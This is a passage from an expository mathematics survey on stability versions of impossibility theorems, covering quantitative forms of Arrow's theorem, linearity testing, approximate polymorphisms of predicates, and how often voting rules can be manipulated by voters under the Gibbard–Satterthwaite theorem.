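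Mossel gives a complete list of those rules. With three alternatives, some of the rules always return one voter's ranking, or always return its reverse. The others always put a particular alternative first, or always put it last, and may use any rule to order the other two. With more alternatives, the rule sorts them into tiers fixed in advance. It orders a tier of three or more by one voter's ranking or its reverse, and may order a tier of two by any rule. All these rules are degenerate, because each one follows or reverses one voter's ranking of some alternatives, or fixes part of the group ranking regardless of the votes.

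Mossel then proved that for three alternatives, a rule whose chance of a cycle is below

δ = exp(−C/ε²¹)

is within distance ε of a rule on the list. C is a fixed positive constant, and δ does not depend on the number of voters. With k alternatives the distance is at most k²ε. The theorem assumes that independence holds exactly and that voters submit rankings without ties under impartial culture. It requires neither balance nor unanimity, and it extends to independent voters who share any distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability equal to that of its reverse.

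Mossel expected that the true δ would be a fixed power of ε, and Keller proved it within a year. His δ is a constant times (ε/k²)³, under the same assumptions, though his proof does not extend directly to the other distributions. The cube is necessary apart from a logarithmic factor. Suppose a always beats b, while a beats c and c beats b except with probability ε each. This rule is at distance ε from a rule on Mossel's list, and it produces a cycle only when both exceptions occur, so that c beats a and b beats c. Each exception requires an unusually large majority, and voters who prefer c to a tend not to prefer b to c. When the number of voters is large, the chance of a cycle is therefore only about ε³ log(1/ε), compared with ε² if the exceptions were independent. Kalai's linear bound thus cannot hold for unbalanced rules, as Keller's *On The Probability of a Rational Outcome for Generalized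 Social Welfare Functions* (2009) had already shown by example.

### Pivotal voters

Mossel's proof builds on a short argument for the exact theorem. A voter is pivotal in a contest if, given everyone else's votes, switching his own would change the result. Suppose voter 1 is pivotal between a and b for some pattern of the others' votes, and voter 2 is pivotal between b and c for some pattern. Fix both patterns. Between c and a, let voter 1 vote the opposite way to his b–c vote, and let everyone else vote the opposite way to their a–b vote. Then nobody's preferences are cyclic, however voter 1 votes between a and b and however voter 2 votes between b and c. These votes settle the result between c and a, and each of the two voters can make the result of his own contest match it, which creates a cycle in the group ranking.

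Proving that cycles are common requires showing that the two voters are often pivotal in the same election. Suppose each is pivotal in his contest with probability at least ε. Whether voter 1 is pivotal depends on the a–b votes, and whether voter 2 is pivotal depends on the b–c votes. These votes are correlated, so the two events could exclude each other. For example, if everyone who preferred a to b also preferred c to b, then a majority for a over b would rule out a majority for b over c.

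Reverse hypercontractivity, an inequality that Christer Borell proved in 1982, shows that this cannot happen under impartial culture. A third of the rankings break the pattern, which makes each voter random enough for the inequality to apply. If one event depends only on the a–b votes, another depends only on the b–c votes, and each has probability at least ε, then they occur together with probability at least ε³, however many voters there are. When both voters are pivotal, at least one of the 36 combinations of their rankings produces a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is at least ε³/36. If each is pivotal a tenth of the time, this bound is one election in 36,000.

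The remaining rules do not have two such voters. If no voter has much influence on more than one contest, the rule behaves much like one that compares vote totals with thresholds. Cycles then occur with substantial probability unless one alternative nearly always comes first or last. If a single voter has influence on several contests, Mossel splits the profiles according to that voter's six possible rankings and applies the previous case to each, concluding that either cycles appear or the rule is close to one on the list.

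### How small the constants are

The comparison with thresholds works only if "not much influence" means an extremely small number, and this makes Mossel's δ tiny. For three alternatives and a distance of 0.1, δ is exp(−C × 10²¹). Mossel gives no value for C, but if it were 1, the exact theorem's guarantee of 6⁻ⁿ would be stronger for any electorate below 5 × 10²⁰ voters. He also proved a bound that depends on n and is far better for electorates of ordinary size. If ε is below 1/324 and the chance of a cycle is below ε³/(36n³), the distance is at most 10k²ε. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 with 101 voters and three alternatives, this bound requires the chance of a cycle to be below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

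Keller's lower bound of ε³/50,000 has a respectable constant, but it applies only to rules within 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰³ of one on the list. A rule that is not on the list must differ from each listed rule in some contest on at least one of the 2ⁿ patterns of votes, so it can be this close only if there are more than 500,003 voters. For all other rules, Keller relies on Mossel's theorem, which guarantees a chance of only exp(−C′ × 2¹⁰⁵⁰⁰⁰⁶³), where C′ is Mossel's constant. Keller calls his overall constant extremely small and lists improving it as an open problem. The general theorems therefore show that the chance of a cycle cannot approach zero as the electorate grows unless the rule approaches a degenerate one. They give no useful estimate for a particular unbalanced rule, although Kalai's formula gives one for odd rules.

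### Relaxing independence instead

One could also require a proper group ranking every time and let independence fail occasionally. Mossel presents an argument by the computer scientist Noam Nisan that this does not help. Suppose that, for every pair of alternatives a and b, the group's order of the two changes with probability at most η when a random profile is redrawn with each voter's preference between a and b kept fixed. We can then define a new rule that looks only at the votes between a and b and picks the order that the old rule gives most often for those votes.

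The new rule satisfies independence exactly. It differs from the old rule with probability at most η on each pair, so with three alternatives the two rules differ with probability at most 3η. Since the old rule never gives a cycle, the new rule gives one with probability at most 3η. If η is below δ/3, where δ is the threshold for the probability of a cycle in the quantitative theorem, the new rule is close to a rule on Mossel's list, and so is the old rule. The proved value of δ is tiny, so the proved threshold for η is tiny too.

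## When nearly obeying a rule forces closeness to full obedience

The quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem are stability theorems. In a stability theorem, for every distance ε > 0 there is a tolerance δ > 0 such that any rule that violates a condition with probability at most δ is within distance ε of a rule that never violates it. The same δ must work for every number of voters. Otherwise the theorem would be trivial, because a fixed number of voters allows only finitely many rules, and one could choose δ below their smallest nonzero violation probability.

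Whether an impossibility still holds when its conditions are relaxed depends on stability, which means that any rule that nearly satisfies the conditions is close to one that fully satisfies them. If stability holds and every exact solution is degenerate, every near-solution is almost degenerate. If stability holds and there is no exact solution, every rule violates the conditions at or above some fixed positive rate. If stability fails, a useful rule may satisfy the conditions almost always without resembling any exact solution.

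The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hyers-Ulam-Rassias stability* traces the subject to a question Stanisław Ulam asked in 1940: must a function that almost preserves addition be close to one that preserves it exactly? The answer is sometimes no, and *Corona Rigidity* (2022) gives a family of counterexamples in which the only exact solution is trivial. For example, suppose a map sends mark k on a dial with 100 marks, numbered from 0, to mark k on a dial with 101. Adding two marks and then applying the map gives a result at most one mark away from applying the map first and then adding. With more marks on both dials, this error is a smaller angle. But the only map that preserves addition exactly sends every mark to 0, because 100 copies of the image of mark 1 must add up to 0 on the second dial, which happens only if that image is 0. The approximate map is far from this one, since it sends mark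 50 almost to the opposite side of the dial from 0.

A well-known problem is whether two matrices that almost commute, so that the order of multiplication hardly matters, are near two that commute exactly. *Abelian groups are polynomially stable* (2018) notes that the answer depends on the kind of matrix and on how one measures distance. *Almost commuting permutations are near commuting permutations* (2014) proved that two rearrangements of a list that almost commute are near two that commute exactly, however long the list.

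### The linearity test

In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proved a stability theorem with very good constants that later became a tool for checking proofs. Let f be a function that maps n bits to one bit. It is linear if f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y) for all inputs x and y, where ⊕ is XOR. Every linear function equals 1 exactly when an odd number of the input bits in some fixed set are 1. The test picks x and y at random and checks the equation by looking up f at x, y and x ⊕ y. If the equation fails with probability at most δ, then f differs from some linear function on at most a fraction δ of inputs.

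For example, take x₁ ⊕ x₂ on three bits and change its value at 111:

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The test fails on 18 of the 64 pairs of inputs, or 28%. By the theorem, some linear function therefore differs from f on at most 28% of inputs. The closest linear function differs on 12.5%.

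One can recover the linear function from f alone. A linear function's value at 111 is the XOR of its values at y and 111 ⊕ y, for any y. Each y therefore gives an estimate of the value at 111, namely f(y) ⊕ f(111 ⊕ y). Six of the eight estimates are 0, which is correct, and two are 1. Taking the majority also gives the correct value at every other input.

A proof in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare assumes that the test fails with probability below 2/9 and defines g(x) as the majority vote at x.

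1. The votes at x from two random inputs y and z agree whenever f(y) ⊕ f(z) and f(x ⊕ y) ⊕ f(x ⊕ z) both equal f(y ⊕ z). Each of these is a random instance of the test and holds with probability above 7/9, so the votes agree with probability above 5/9. This is possible only if more than two thirds of the votes at x are the same.
2. For any x and y, choose a random z. The equations g(x) = f(z) ⊕ f(x ⊕ z), g(y) = f(z) ⊕ f(y ⊕ z) and g(x ⊕ y) = f(x ⊕ z) ⊕ f(y ⊕ z) each fail less than a third of the time, so for some z all three hold. Combining them gives g(x) ⊕ g(y) = g(x ⊕ y), so g is linear.
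3. Wherever f differs from g, at least half of the votes contradict f, and each such vote is a failed test. The distance from f to g is therefore at most twice the failure rate.

*Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates* (Alekseev and Filmus, 2025) reproduces a proof by Bellare and colleagues that removes the factor of two. The proof uses the same Fourier coefficients as Kalai's argument about voting. When bits are written as +1 and −1, XOR becomes multiplication and each linear function is a product of some of the bits. If the test fails with probability δ, the average of f(x)f(y)f(xy) is 1 − 2δ. Multiplying out shows that this average is also the sum of the cubes of f's coefficients. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so the sum of the cubes is at most the largest coefficient. Since each coefficient is 1 minus twice the distance from f to the corresponding product, some linear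 function is within distance δ of f.

In other number systems, the guarantee of closeness can fail abruptly once the failure rate reaches a threshold. The MIT notes consider arithmetic modulo 9, where 8 + 1 = 0, and a function that rounds each number to the nearest multiple of 3. Rounding respects addition unless both numbers are one above a multiple of 3 or both are one below, so the test fails with probability exactly 2/9. Yet the function disagrees with every linear function on at least two thirds of the inputs. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong (2026), in *Lecture 12*, name a similar example after Coppersmith and state that it is the worst case, since any function with a failure rate below 2/9 must be close to a linear one.

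### Combining records column by column

Linearity testing and Arrow's theorem are instances of the same problem. Suppose n people each submit a record of m entries, and call the set of valid records the predicate. For each of the m positions, a function combines the n people's entries into one. These functions form a polymorphism of the predicate if valid submissions always produce a valid combined record, and an approximate polymorphism if they nearly always do.

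In linearity testing, the valid records are those of the form (a, b, a ⊕ b). In Arrow's theorem with three alternatives, the columns are the three pairwise contests, and the only invalid records are the two cycles, 000 and 111. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means each column has its own function.

*Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (Nehama, 2018) gives another example, in which a committee will deploy a network protocol if and only if the protocol is both secure and scalable.

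| Voters | Secure? | Scalable? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | yes | yes | yes |
| One third | no | yes | no |
| One third | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this "doctrinal paradox" in 1986. It occurs about a quarter of the time in a large committee if each voter decides on the two premises by tossing fair coins. Only about a quarter of the voters then favour deployment, so the committee almost always votes against it, but majorities still accept both premises in about a quarter of cases.

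Mossel credits List and Pettit with showing that if the same non-constant function is applied to each of the three columns and the result is always consistent, the function must be an oligarchy. An oligarchy answers yes only if every member of some fixed group does, and a dictatorship is an oligarchy of one.

Nehama asked whether allowing a small rate of inconsistency makes other rules possible. He proved that if a rule's inconsistency rate is below a constant times ε⁴/n², where n is the number of voters, then the rule is within distance ε of an oligarchy or rejects one of the premises almost every time. For 1,000 voters and a distance of 0.1, this threshold is the constant times 10⁻¹⁰. Because the threshold shrinks as n grows, it remained possible that a large committee could use a very different rule and still rarely be inconsistent. *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019),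 by Filmus, Lifshitz, Minzer and Mossel, ruled this out with a threshold that does not depend on n.

Functions that fail much more often still have some structure. *Approximate Polymorphisms* (Chase, Filmus and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a single function gives consistent results more than about 81.5% of the time, it must be correlated with the XOR of some small set of voters' answers. This threshold is the best possible, although researchers had conjectured that it would be 75%, the rate that majority rule achieves.

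### The theorem for all predicates over two symbols

Alekseev and Filmus proved stability for every predicate whose entries are 0 or 1. If the functions for the columns nearly always produce a valid record, each is close to the corresponding function of a single exact polymorphism. The submissions may follow any distribution that gives every valid record a positive probability, as long as people choose independently. The tolerance δ for invalid records depends on the predicate, the distribution and the required closeness ε, but not on the number of people.

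The proof is modelled on the triangle removal lemma, a result about graphs. If a graph has only a tiny fraction of the possible triangles, they can all be destroyed by deleting a small fraction of the possible edges. The lemma's proof divides the vertices into a bounded number of groups so that the edges between most pairs of groups look random. It then deletes the edges inside each group, and the edges between any two groups where those edges are few or do not look random. If any triangle survived, its corners would lie in three groups with many random-looking edges between them, and those groups alone would contain more triangles than the whole graph has.

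The version for polymorphisms is simplest when each person may say yes to at most one of two proposals, and the group must do the same:

1. A lemma by Chris Jones provides a bounded set J of people such that, once their votes are fixed, usually nobody else has much influence on either result.
2. For each way J can vote on a proposal, change the result to no if somebody else still has much influence or if a yes has become rare. This alters the result on only a few profiles.
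3. Suppose the altered rule ever accepts both proposals. For those votes by J, each original function must give a yes with noticeable probability, and nobody outside J has much influence.
4. A theorem called "It Ain't Over Till It's Over" shows that such a result usually remains open even after most votes have come in at random. Reveal votes until each remaining person is undecided on at most one proposal. The two results are then independent, so both are yes with noticeable probability. This contradicts the assumption that the original rule almost never accepted both.

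With other predicates, changing a result to "no" can make a valid record invalid. Alekseev and Filmus therefore use a more careful rounding procedure, and they use linearity testing to handle columns linked by XOR.

Their general bound on δ is extremely small because J can be huge. Each round of the search for J may enlarge it from j people to j + 2ʲ, so its size can grow from 1 to 3, 11, 2059 and then more than 2²⁰⁵⁹. The chance that everybody in J votes in one particular way shrinks exponentially with the size of J, and δ must be smaller still. The dependence of δ on ε is called tower-type because it involves a tower of exponents whose height grows as ε shrinks. Like the general theorems about cycles, this one therefore gives no usable estimate for any real committee.

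The tower may be an artifact of the proof. When changing a 1 to a 0 never makes a valid record invalid, as with the two proposals, Alekseev and Filmus show that a δ of about exp(−1/ε^C) is small enough, for some constant C. For XOR, δ can be proportional to ε under every distribution that the theorem covers. They conjecture that the best dependence of δ on ε is polynomial or even linear for all predicates.

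### When one function must serve every column

The theorem lets each column have its own function. If every column must use the same function, stability can fail. In one example, the valid records are (a, b, NAND(a, b)), where NAND is 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Only dictatorships always give a valid record when used on all three columns.

Chase and colleagues found another function that almost always works. If at most 60% of the entries in a column are 1, the function returns the AND of persons 1 and 2's entries, which is 1 only if both entered 1. Otherwise, it returns their OR, which is 1 if at least one of them entered 1.

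When people choose valid records uniformly at random, about half of the entries in the first two columns are 1. In the third column, about three quarters are. The function therefore uses AND on the first two columns and OR on the third. Writing x and y for the first two columns, the combined record is valid because

NAND(x₁ AND x₂, y₁ AND y₂) = NAND(x₁, y₁) OR NAND(x₂, y₂).

Both sides are 0 exactly when all four entries are 1. With 1,000 people, the probability that a column falls on the wrong side of the 60% line is less than one in a billion. Yet on uniformly random inputs, the function differs from every dictatorship at least a quarter of the time.

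If each column can have its own function, the example no longer contradicts stability. AND for the first two columns and OR for the third form an exact solution, and the single function is close to the corresponding function on each column. The same construction works for a group of any size. Allowing rare failures therefore replaces the dictator with an oligarchy, which is a modest gain.

The trick works because the third column has a different share of 1s, so one function can behave differently there. Chase and colleagues proved that when the last column is a function of the others and people choose uniformly, only NAND and NOR (which is 1 only if all inputs are 0) cause this problem. For all other such predicates, a single function that nearly always works is close to an exact solution, a constant, a dictatorship or the reverse of a dictatorship.

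### Sorting objects into categories

Relaxing a condition can also make it ineffective. Suppose 100 members of a department each propose how to assign four courses to three teachers, and every teacher must get at least one course. For each course, a separate function combines the members' proposals for that course. Maniquet and Mongin showed that, with at least three teachers and at least as many courses as teachers, one member must be a dictator if the combined assignment always gives every teacher a course and follows the members whenever they all give a course to the same teacher.

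*Classification aggregation* (Filmus 2026) shows that the unanimity condition barely restricts a rule once rare failures are allowed. For example, suppose a rule assigns course 1 to teacher 1, course 2 to teacher 2, and courses 3 and 4 to teacher 3, except that it follows the members on any course where all 100 of them agree. This rule satisfies unanimity and can leave a teacher without a course only if the members are unanimous about some course. If they choose independently and each is equally likely to choose any teacher for a given course, the chance of that is below 10⁻⁴⁶. The rule is far from a dictatorship because it almost always ignores the members.

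A stability theorem therefore has to account for exact solutions that violate unanimity. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) calls one kind of exact solution a "certificate". A certificate fixes enough columns in advance to guarantee a valid record. Mossel's rules that always put one alternative first are certificates for Arrow's problem. In the department, a certificate gives each teacher one particular course regardless of the proposals.

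Filmus replaces unanimity with the condition that no teacher receives any given course with probability 1 − ε or more. Rare profiles alone cannot satisfy this condition. If the rule also leaves a teacher without a course with probability at most δ, then there is a single member whose proposal it follows on every course, except with probability ε for each course, possibly after swapping the teachers' names in a fixed way. δ does not depend on the number of members. It is proportional to ε⁴ when there are equally many courses and teachers, but when there are more courses than teachers, the proof gives only a tower-type bound.

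The impossibility doesn't arise with two courses and two teachers. A voter who gives course 1 to one teacher must give course 2 to the other, so when the number of voters is odd, majority votes on the two courses always choose different teachers.

Nobody has proved stability for all predicates with three or more symbols. Alekseev and Filmus proved it when every column is flexible, meaning that some valid record stays valid whatever symbol is in that column. Four courses and three teachers meet this condition, because one course can go to any teacher once the other three cover all the teachers. The condition fails with equal numbers of courses and teachers, so Filmus had to use a different argument for that case. The simplest predicate that the general method cannot handle has three columns with entries 0, 1 or 2, and a record is valid unless its entries sum to a multiple of 3.

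## How often a voting rule can be manipulated

The voting theorems so far treated every ballot as the voter's true ranking. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that under almost every voting rule, a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Later theorems show that opportunities to do this cannot become exponentially rare as the electorate grows, unless the rule is close to one of the exceptions. But the minimum frequencies proved for rules in general are far too small to matter in any real election.

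### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The rules in this section use the voters' rankings to choose a single winner instead of a group ranking. A manipulation is a false report that brings a voter an outcome he truly prefers, and a rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever manipulate it. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that if at least three alternatives can win, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, which always elect one particular voter's favourite among the alternatives that can win. With only two alternatives, other rules can be strategy-proof too. Majority vote is one, because a voter can never gain by voting for the alternative he likes less.

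Plurality voting elects the alternative that the most voters rank first. Suppose there are three voters, and ties go to the alternative that comes first in the alphabet:

| Voter | True ranking | Honest vote | Vote if voter 3 lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | a | a |
| 2 | b, a, c | b | b |
| 3 | c, b, a | c | b |
| Winner | | a, on a three-way tie | b |

Voter 3 prefers b to a, so he gains by abandoning his favourite.

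Under other rules a voter can gain by ranking a rival to his favourite lower than he really would. Mossel gives an example for the Borda count, which adds up each alternative's positions in the voters' rankings and elects the one with the lowest sum. If one voter ranks a, b, c, d and another ranks c, a, d, b, then a wins with 1 + 2 = 3 against 4 for c. If the second voter instead reports c, d, b, a, the sum for a rises to 5 and his favourite, c, wins.

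The theorem guarantees only that at least one profile is manipulable, meaning that at least one voter can manipulate on it. Soon after the theorem appeared, the economist Prasanta Pattanaik wrote that nobody need worry unduly about strategic voting if it is very unlikely (quoted in Xia 2022, *The Impact of a Coalition*). A rule that follows voter 1 on all but a handful of profiles is manipulable on very few, but it is almost a dictatorship. The question is whether a rule far from the theorem's exceptions can also be manipulable on very few profiles.

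### Manipulation power

Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, measured manipulability by drawing a profile under impartial culture and then drawing another random ranking for voter i to report instead of his own. Voter i's manipulation power, Mᵢ, is the probability that he prefers the resulting winner to the one his true ranking would produce. Mᵢ does not account for how much he gains, which *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures in extra honest ballots.

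In the three-voter example, voter 3 can manipulate when the others vote for a and b and his ranking is c, b, a, or when they vote for a and c and his ranking is b, c, a. Each situation has probability 2/9 × 1/6, and a random ranking has a 1/3 chance of putting the alternative he needs to vote for first. His power is therefore 2 × 2/9 × 1/6 × 1/3 = 2/81. The other two voters have the same power, so the total is 2/27, or about 0.074.

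Friedgut and colleagues proved that if a rule on three alternatives is at distance at least ε from every dictatorship and from every rule with only two possible winners, then

M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ ≥ Cε⁶,

where C is a positive constant that does not depend on the number of voters. If the rule is also neutral, which means that it treats all alternatives alike, the total is at least C′ε² for another constant C′. So if a randomly chosen voter submits a random ranking, he gains with probability at least Cε⁶/n, or C′ε²/n under a neutral rule.

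No lower bound on the voters' total manipulation power can grow with the number of voters, n, because a rule that applies plurality to the first three voters and ignores everyone else has a total power of 2/27 however many voters there are. Friedgut and colleagues left open whether some voter must always have a power well above 1/n.

### From manipulation to cycles

The proof starts with a rule that voters can rarely manipulate, converts it into one that rarely produces cyclic group rankings, and then applies the quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem.

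It begins by showing that if the total power is small, the position of c has little effect on the choice between a and b. With every voter's preference between a and b fixed, each voter can only choose whether to put c above, between or below them. Suppose one voter moves c down, and the winner changes from a to something else. If his original ranking puts the new winner above a, he has successfully manipulated the rule. If it puts a above the new winner, so does his altered ranking, because moving c down never worsens a's position relative to b or c. A voter who truly held the altered ranking could then manipulate the rule by reporting the original one.

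When manipulations are rare, moving c down on a profile where a wins therefore usually leaves a the winner, and the same is true of b. If this were always so, an inequality that Harris proved in 1960 would make the set of profiles where a wins and the set where b wins overlap at least as much as independent events do. But a and b cannot both win on the same profile, so one of the two sets must be small. Friedgut and colleagues prove that if two profiles are drawn at random so that each voter's preference between a and b is the same in both, the probability that a wins on the first and b on the second is at most 6S, where S is the total power.

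As in Nisan's argument, the next step is to construct a new rule for group rankings that satisfies independence exactly. Given how each voter ranks a against b, the new rule puts first whichever of the two the original rule elects more often. A cycle can occur only if the original rule's winner is the less frequent winner in one of its pairs, which happens with probability at most 3√(6S). The new rule is almost as far from the degenerate solutions of Arrow's problem as the original rule is from dictatorships and two-winner rules.

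By Keller's theorem, the new rule produces cycles with probability at least a constant times ε³. This probability is also at most a constant times √S, so S is at least a constant times ε⁶. For neutral rules, Kalai's bound is linear in ε instead of cubic, so S is at least a constant times ε². The constant C in the ε⁶ bound is extremely small because Keller's constant is, so that bound has no practical use. The constant C′ in the ε² bound is of reasonable size.

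### Four or more alternatives

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a version for neutral rules on k ≥ 4 alternatives. If such a rule is at distance at least ε from every dictatorship, the fraction of profiles that are manipulable is at least

ε²/(10⁴ n³ k³⁰).

Isaksson and colleagues treat each profile as a point and join two points if they differ in only one voter's ranking. The rule divides the points into regions, one for each winner, and every manipulable profile lies on a border between regions. They show that in many joined pairs the winners are a and b, and that in many others the winners are c and d. They connect each a–b pair to each c–d pair by a path that follows one border and then switches to the other. Near the switch, at least three alternatives can win when only a few voters change their rankings. The exact Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem,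 applied to those voters alone, then yields a manipulable profile. Only a limited number of paths can share the same manipulable profile, so there must be many such profiles.

The restriction to neutral rules is more serious than it looks, because neutrality can conflict with treating all voters alike. Suppose two voters rank a and b in opposite orders, and then exchange rankings. To treat the voters alike, a rule must elect the same alternative as before, but to treat the alternatives alike, it must elect the other one. Some elections are also not neutral because a candidate on the ballot cannot take office. In 2010, a dead man received 828 votes for the New York State Senate.

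Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the restriction. For any rule on k ≥ 3 alternatives at distance at least ε from every strategy-proof rule, the manipulable fraction of profiles is at least

ε¹⁵/(10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

Part of their proof resembles the argument about pivotal voters in Arrow's theorem. Suppose voter 1 can often change the winner from a to b, and voter 2 can often change it from a to c. On a profile where both can do so, fixing everyone else's ranking leaves a two-voter rule that has at least three possible winners and depends on both voters, so by the exact theorem it is manipulable. Reverse hypercontractivity shows that such profiles are common when voter 1's ability to make the change depends almost entirely on how people rank a against b, and voter 2's on how they rank a against c. Geometric arguments cover the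 remaining cases.

### What the general bound is worth

With 1,000 voters, three alternatives and a distance of 0.1, the factors are ε¹⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵, n⁶⁷ = 10²⁰¹ and k¹⁶⁶ ≈ 10⁷⁹. The general bound is therefore about 10⁻³³⁴.

This electorate has 6¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁷⁸, possible profiles. The general bound raises the guaranteed number of manipulable profiles from one to about 10⁴⁴⁴, but that is about one profile in 10³³⁴, too few for anyone to encounter one by chance. With fewer than about 395 voters, the general bound is weaker than the exact theorem's guarantee of at least one manipulable profile in 6ⁿ.

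A polynomial lower bound limits how fast the manipulable fraction can shrink as the number of voters grows. Doubling the number of voters divides the general bound by 2⁶⁷, about 10²⁰, whereas it would square a fraction such as 6⁻ⁿ. For a fixed number of alternatives, the manipulable fraction therefore cannot be negligible in the technical sense if the rules stay at a fixed distance from every strategy-proof rule. The bound leaves open how often anyone could manipulate a particular rule in an election of ordinary size.

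Mossel and Rácz did not try to optimise their constants, and they doubt that their methods could give the best possible ones. Much of the loss comes from how they measure distance. Their argument first covers rules that are far from a larger class, consisting of all rules that depend on a single voter or have at most two possible winners. Some of these are manipulable, such as the rule that elects whichever of two alternatives fewer voters prefer. To replace this class with the strategy-proof rules alone, the proof substitutes ε³/(10⁶n¹²k²⁴) for ε in a bound that contains ε⁵. That substitution accounts for the ε¹⁵ and for 60 of the 67 powers of n. A rule that is far from the larger class has a much better guarantee, at least when there are few alternatives:

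| Source | Rules covered | Manipulable fraction at least | Value for ε = 0.1, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaksson and colleagues | Neutral, k ≥ 4 | ε²/(2n³k⁶(k!)²) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ (k = 4) |
| Isaksson and colleagues | Neutral, k ≥ 4 | ε²/(10⁴n³k³⁰) | 9 × 10⁻³⁴ (k = 4) |
| Mossel and Rácz | Far from the larger class, k ≥ 3 | ε⁵/(4n⁷k¹²(k!)⁴) | 4 × 10⁻³⁶ (k = 3) |
| Mossel and Rácz | Far from strategy-proof rules, k ≥ 3 | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷k¹⁶⁶) | 6 × 10⁻³³⁵ (k = 3) |

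The bounds that contain k! are larger for small k but shrink faster than any inverse polynomial as k grows. For neutral rules, the polynomial bound becomes the better of the two at 20 alternatives.

### Plurality and other familiar rules

Plurality is manipulable far more often than these bounds require. One ballot can change the winner only if the two leading alternatives are tied or one vote apart. Under impartial culture, the gap between two totals is typically around √n, so the chance of such a close result is proportional to 1/√n. For three alternatives, the fraction of manipulable profiles is about 1.5/√n by a normal approximation, or 4.6% for 1,000 voters.

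On those profiles, the voters who can manipulate are those who rank the third-placed alternative first and prefer the runner-up to the winner, about a sixth of the electorate. A given voter can therefore manipulate on fewer than 1% of profiles, and this share also shrinks like 1/√n. Isaksson and colleagues cite plurality to show that a general lower bound must fall as n grows. But the number of voters who can manipulate, averaged over all profiles, grows like √n and is between seven and eight for 1,000 voters. Mossel and Rácz ask whether this average must be at least of order √n for every rule that treats voters alike.

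Since their work appeared in a journal in 2015, the main progress has been on particular rules. Xia proved that for plurality, the Borda count and several other common rules, the manipulable fraction under impartial culture is of order 1/√n. For many of these rules, the best earlier lower bound was of order n⁻⁶⁷. If B voters may coordinate their lies, the fraction is of order B/√n until B reaches about √n. The constants may depend exponentially on the number of alternatives. Xia also proved an upper bound of order B/√n for a broad class that includes all these rules. For voting rules in general, his survey of earlier results still lists n⁻⁶⁷ as the lower bound.

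Some manipulations are much rarer than 1/√n. Under Borda or plurality with n voters and k alternatives, a coalition of fixed size that is large enough to ever succeed can make the lowest-scoring alternative win on a fraction of profiles of order (1/√n)ᵏ⁻¹, which is n⁻¹·⁵ for four alternatives.

### Hiding manipulation behind hard computations

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a voting rule might be safe in practice if voters cannot work out how to manipulate it. They constructed a rule for which finding a profitable lie is NP-hard. Bartholdi and James Orlin then proved the same for the single transferable vote, an established rule that repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers each of its votes to that voter's next choice.

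Computational hardness protects against manipulation by a single voter only when there are many alternatives. With three alternatives, a voter has only five false rankings to try, but with 20 there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. For coalitions, manipulation is NP-hard under some rules even when the number of alternatives is small and fixed.

As with encryption, worst-case hardness is not enough to protect a voting rule, because the hard profiles might be rare. The theorems for four or more alternatives weaken the protection further because they count only manipulations that are easy to find. On at least the stated polynomial fraction of profiles, some voter can gain by rearranging four neighbouring alternatives in his ranking. A ranking of 20 alternatives contains 17 such blocks, each with 23 other possible orders, so a voter has at most 391 false rankings to check. Somebody who knows all the rankings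 and can compute the winner could check 1,000 voters in at most 391,000 trials. Isaksson and colleagues and Mossel and Rácz conclude that computational hardness cannot hide manipulations completely.

Computational hardness could still make nearly all manipulations difficult to find. For a neutral rule with 20 alternatives, 1,000 voters and a distance of 0.1 from dictatorship, the polynomial bound guarantees easy manipulations on only about one profile in 10⁵⁴. Friedgut and colleagues gave three reasons why relying on hardness to prevent manipulation was not hopeless after the theorem of Isaksson and colleagues. One was that the theorem covered only neutral rules, but Mossel and Rácz have since removed that limitation.

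Another reason is that real votes are not uniformly distributed. No lower bound can hold for every distribution, since some distributions avoid all of a rule's manipulable profiles. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, shows that even large coalitions can almost never manipulate plurality once enough extra voters share one ranking.

The remaining reason is that very few voters may be able to manipulate. For instance, if a rule applies plurality to the first three voters and ignores the rest, no other voter can affect the outcome. A theorem showing that some voter can profit from lying therefore doesn't rule out that most voters cannot.

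The evidence against hardness is more direct for coalitions under ordinary rules. In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) studied coalitions of c√n voters, out of n, under a broad class of rules based on scores. As c grows from zero, the probability that the coalition can manipulate a random profile rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Guessing that a coalition can't manipulate is therefore nearly always right if it is much smaller than √n, and guessing that it can is nearly always right if it is much larger. Mossel and colleagues take the smooth rise as a sign that deciding whether a coalition can manipulate may seldom be hard in practice.

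## How much a voter or trader can gain by lying

A voting rule might be acceptable even if voters can often gain by lying, as long as the gain is always small. To measure the gain, suppose each voter assigns every alternative a utility between 0 and 1 that agrees with his ranking. A rule is ε-strategy-proof if no false report raises a voter's expected utility by more than ε, whatever the other voters report, where the expectation is over the rule's random choices.

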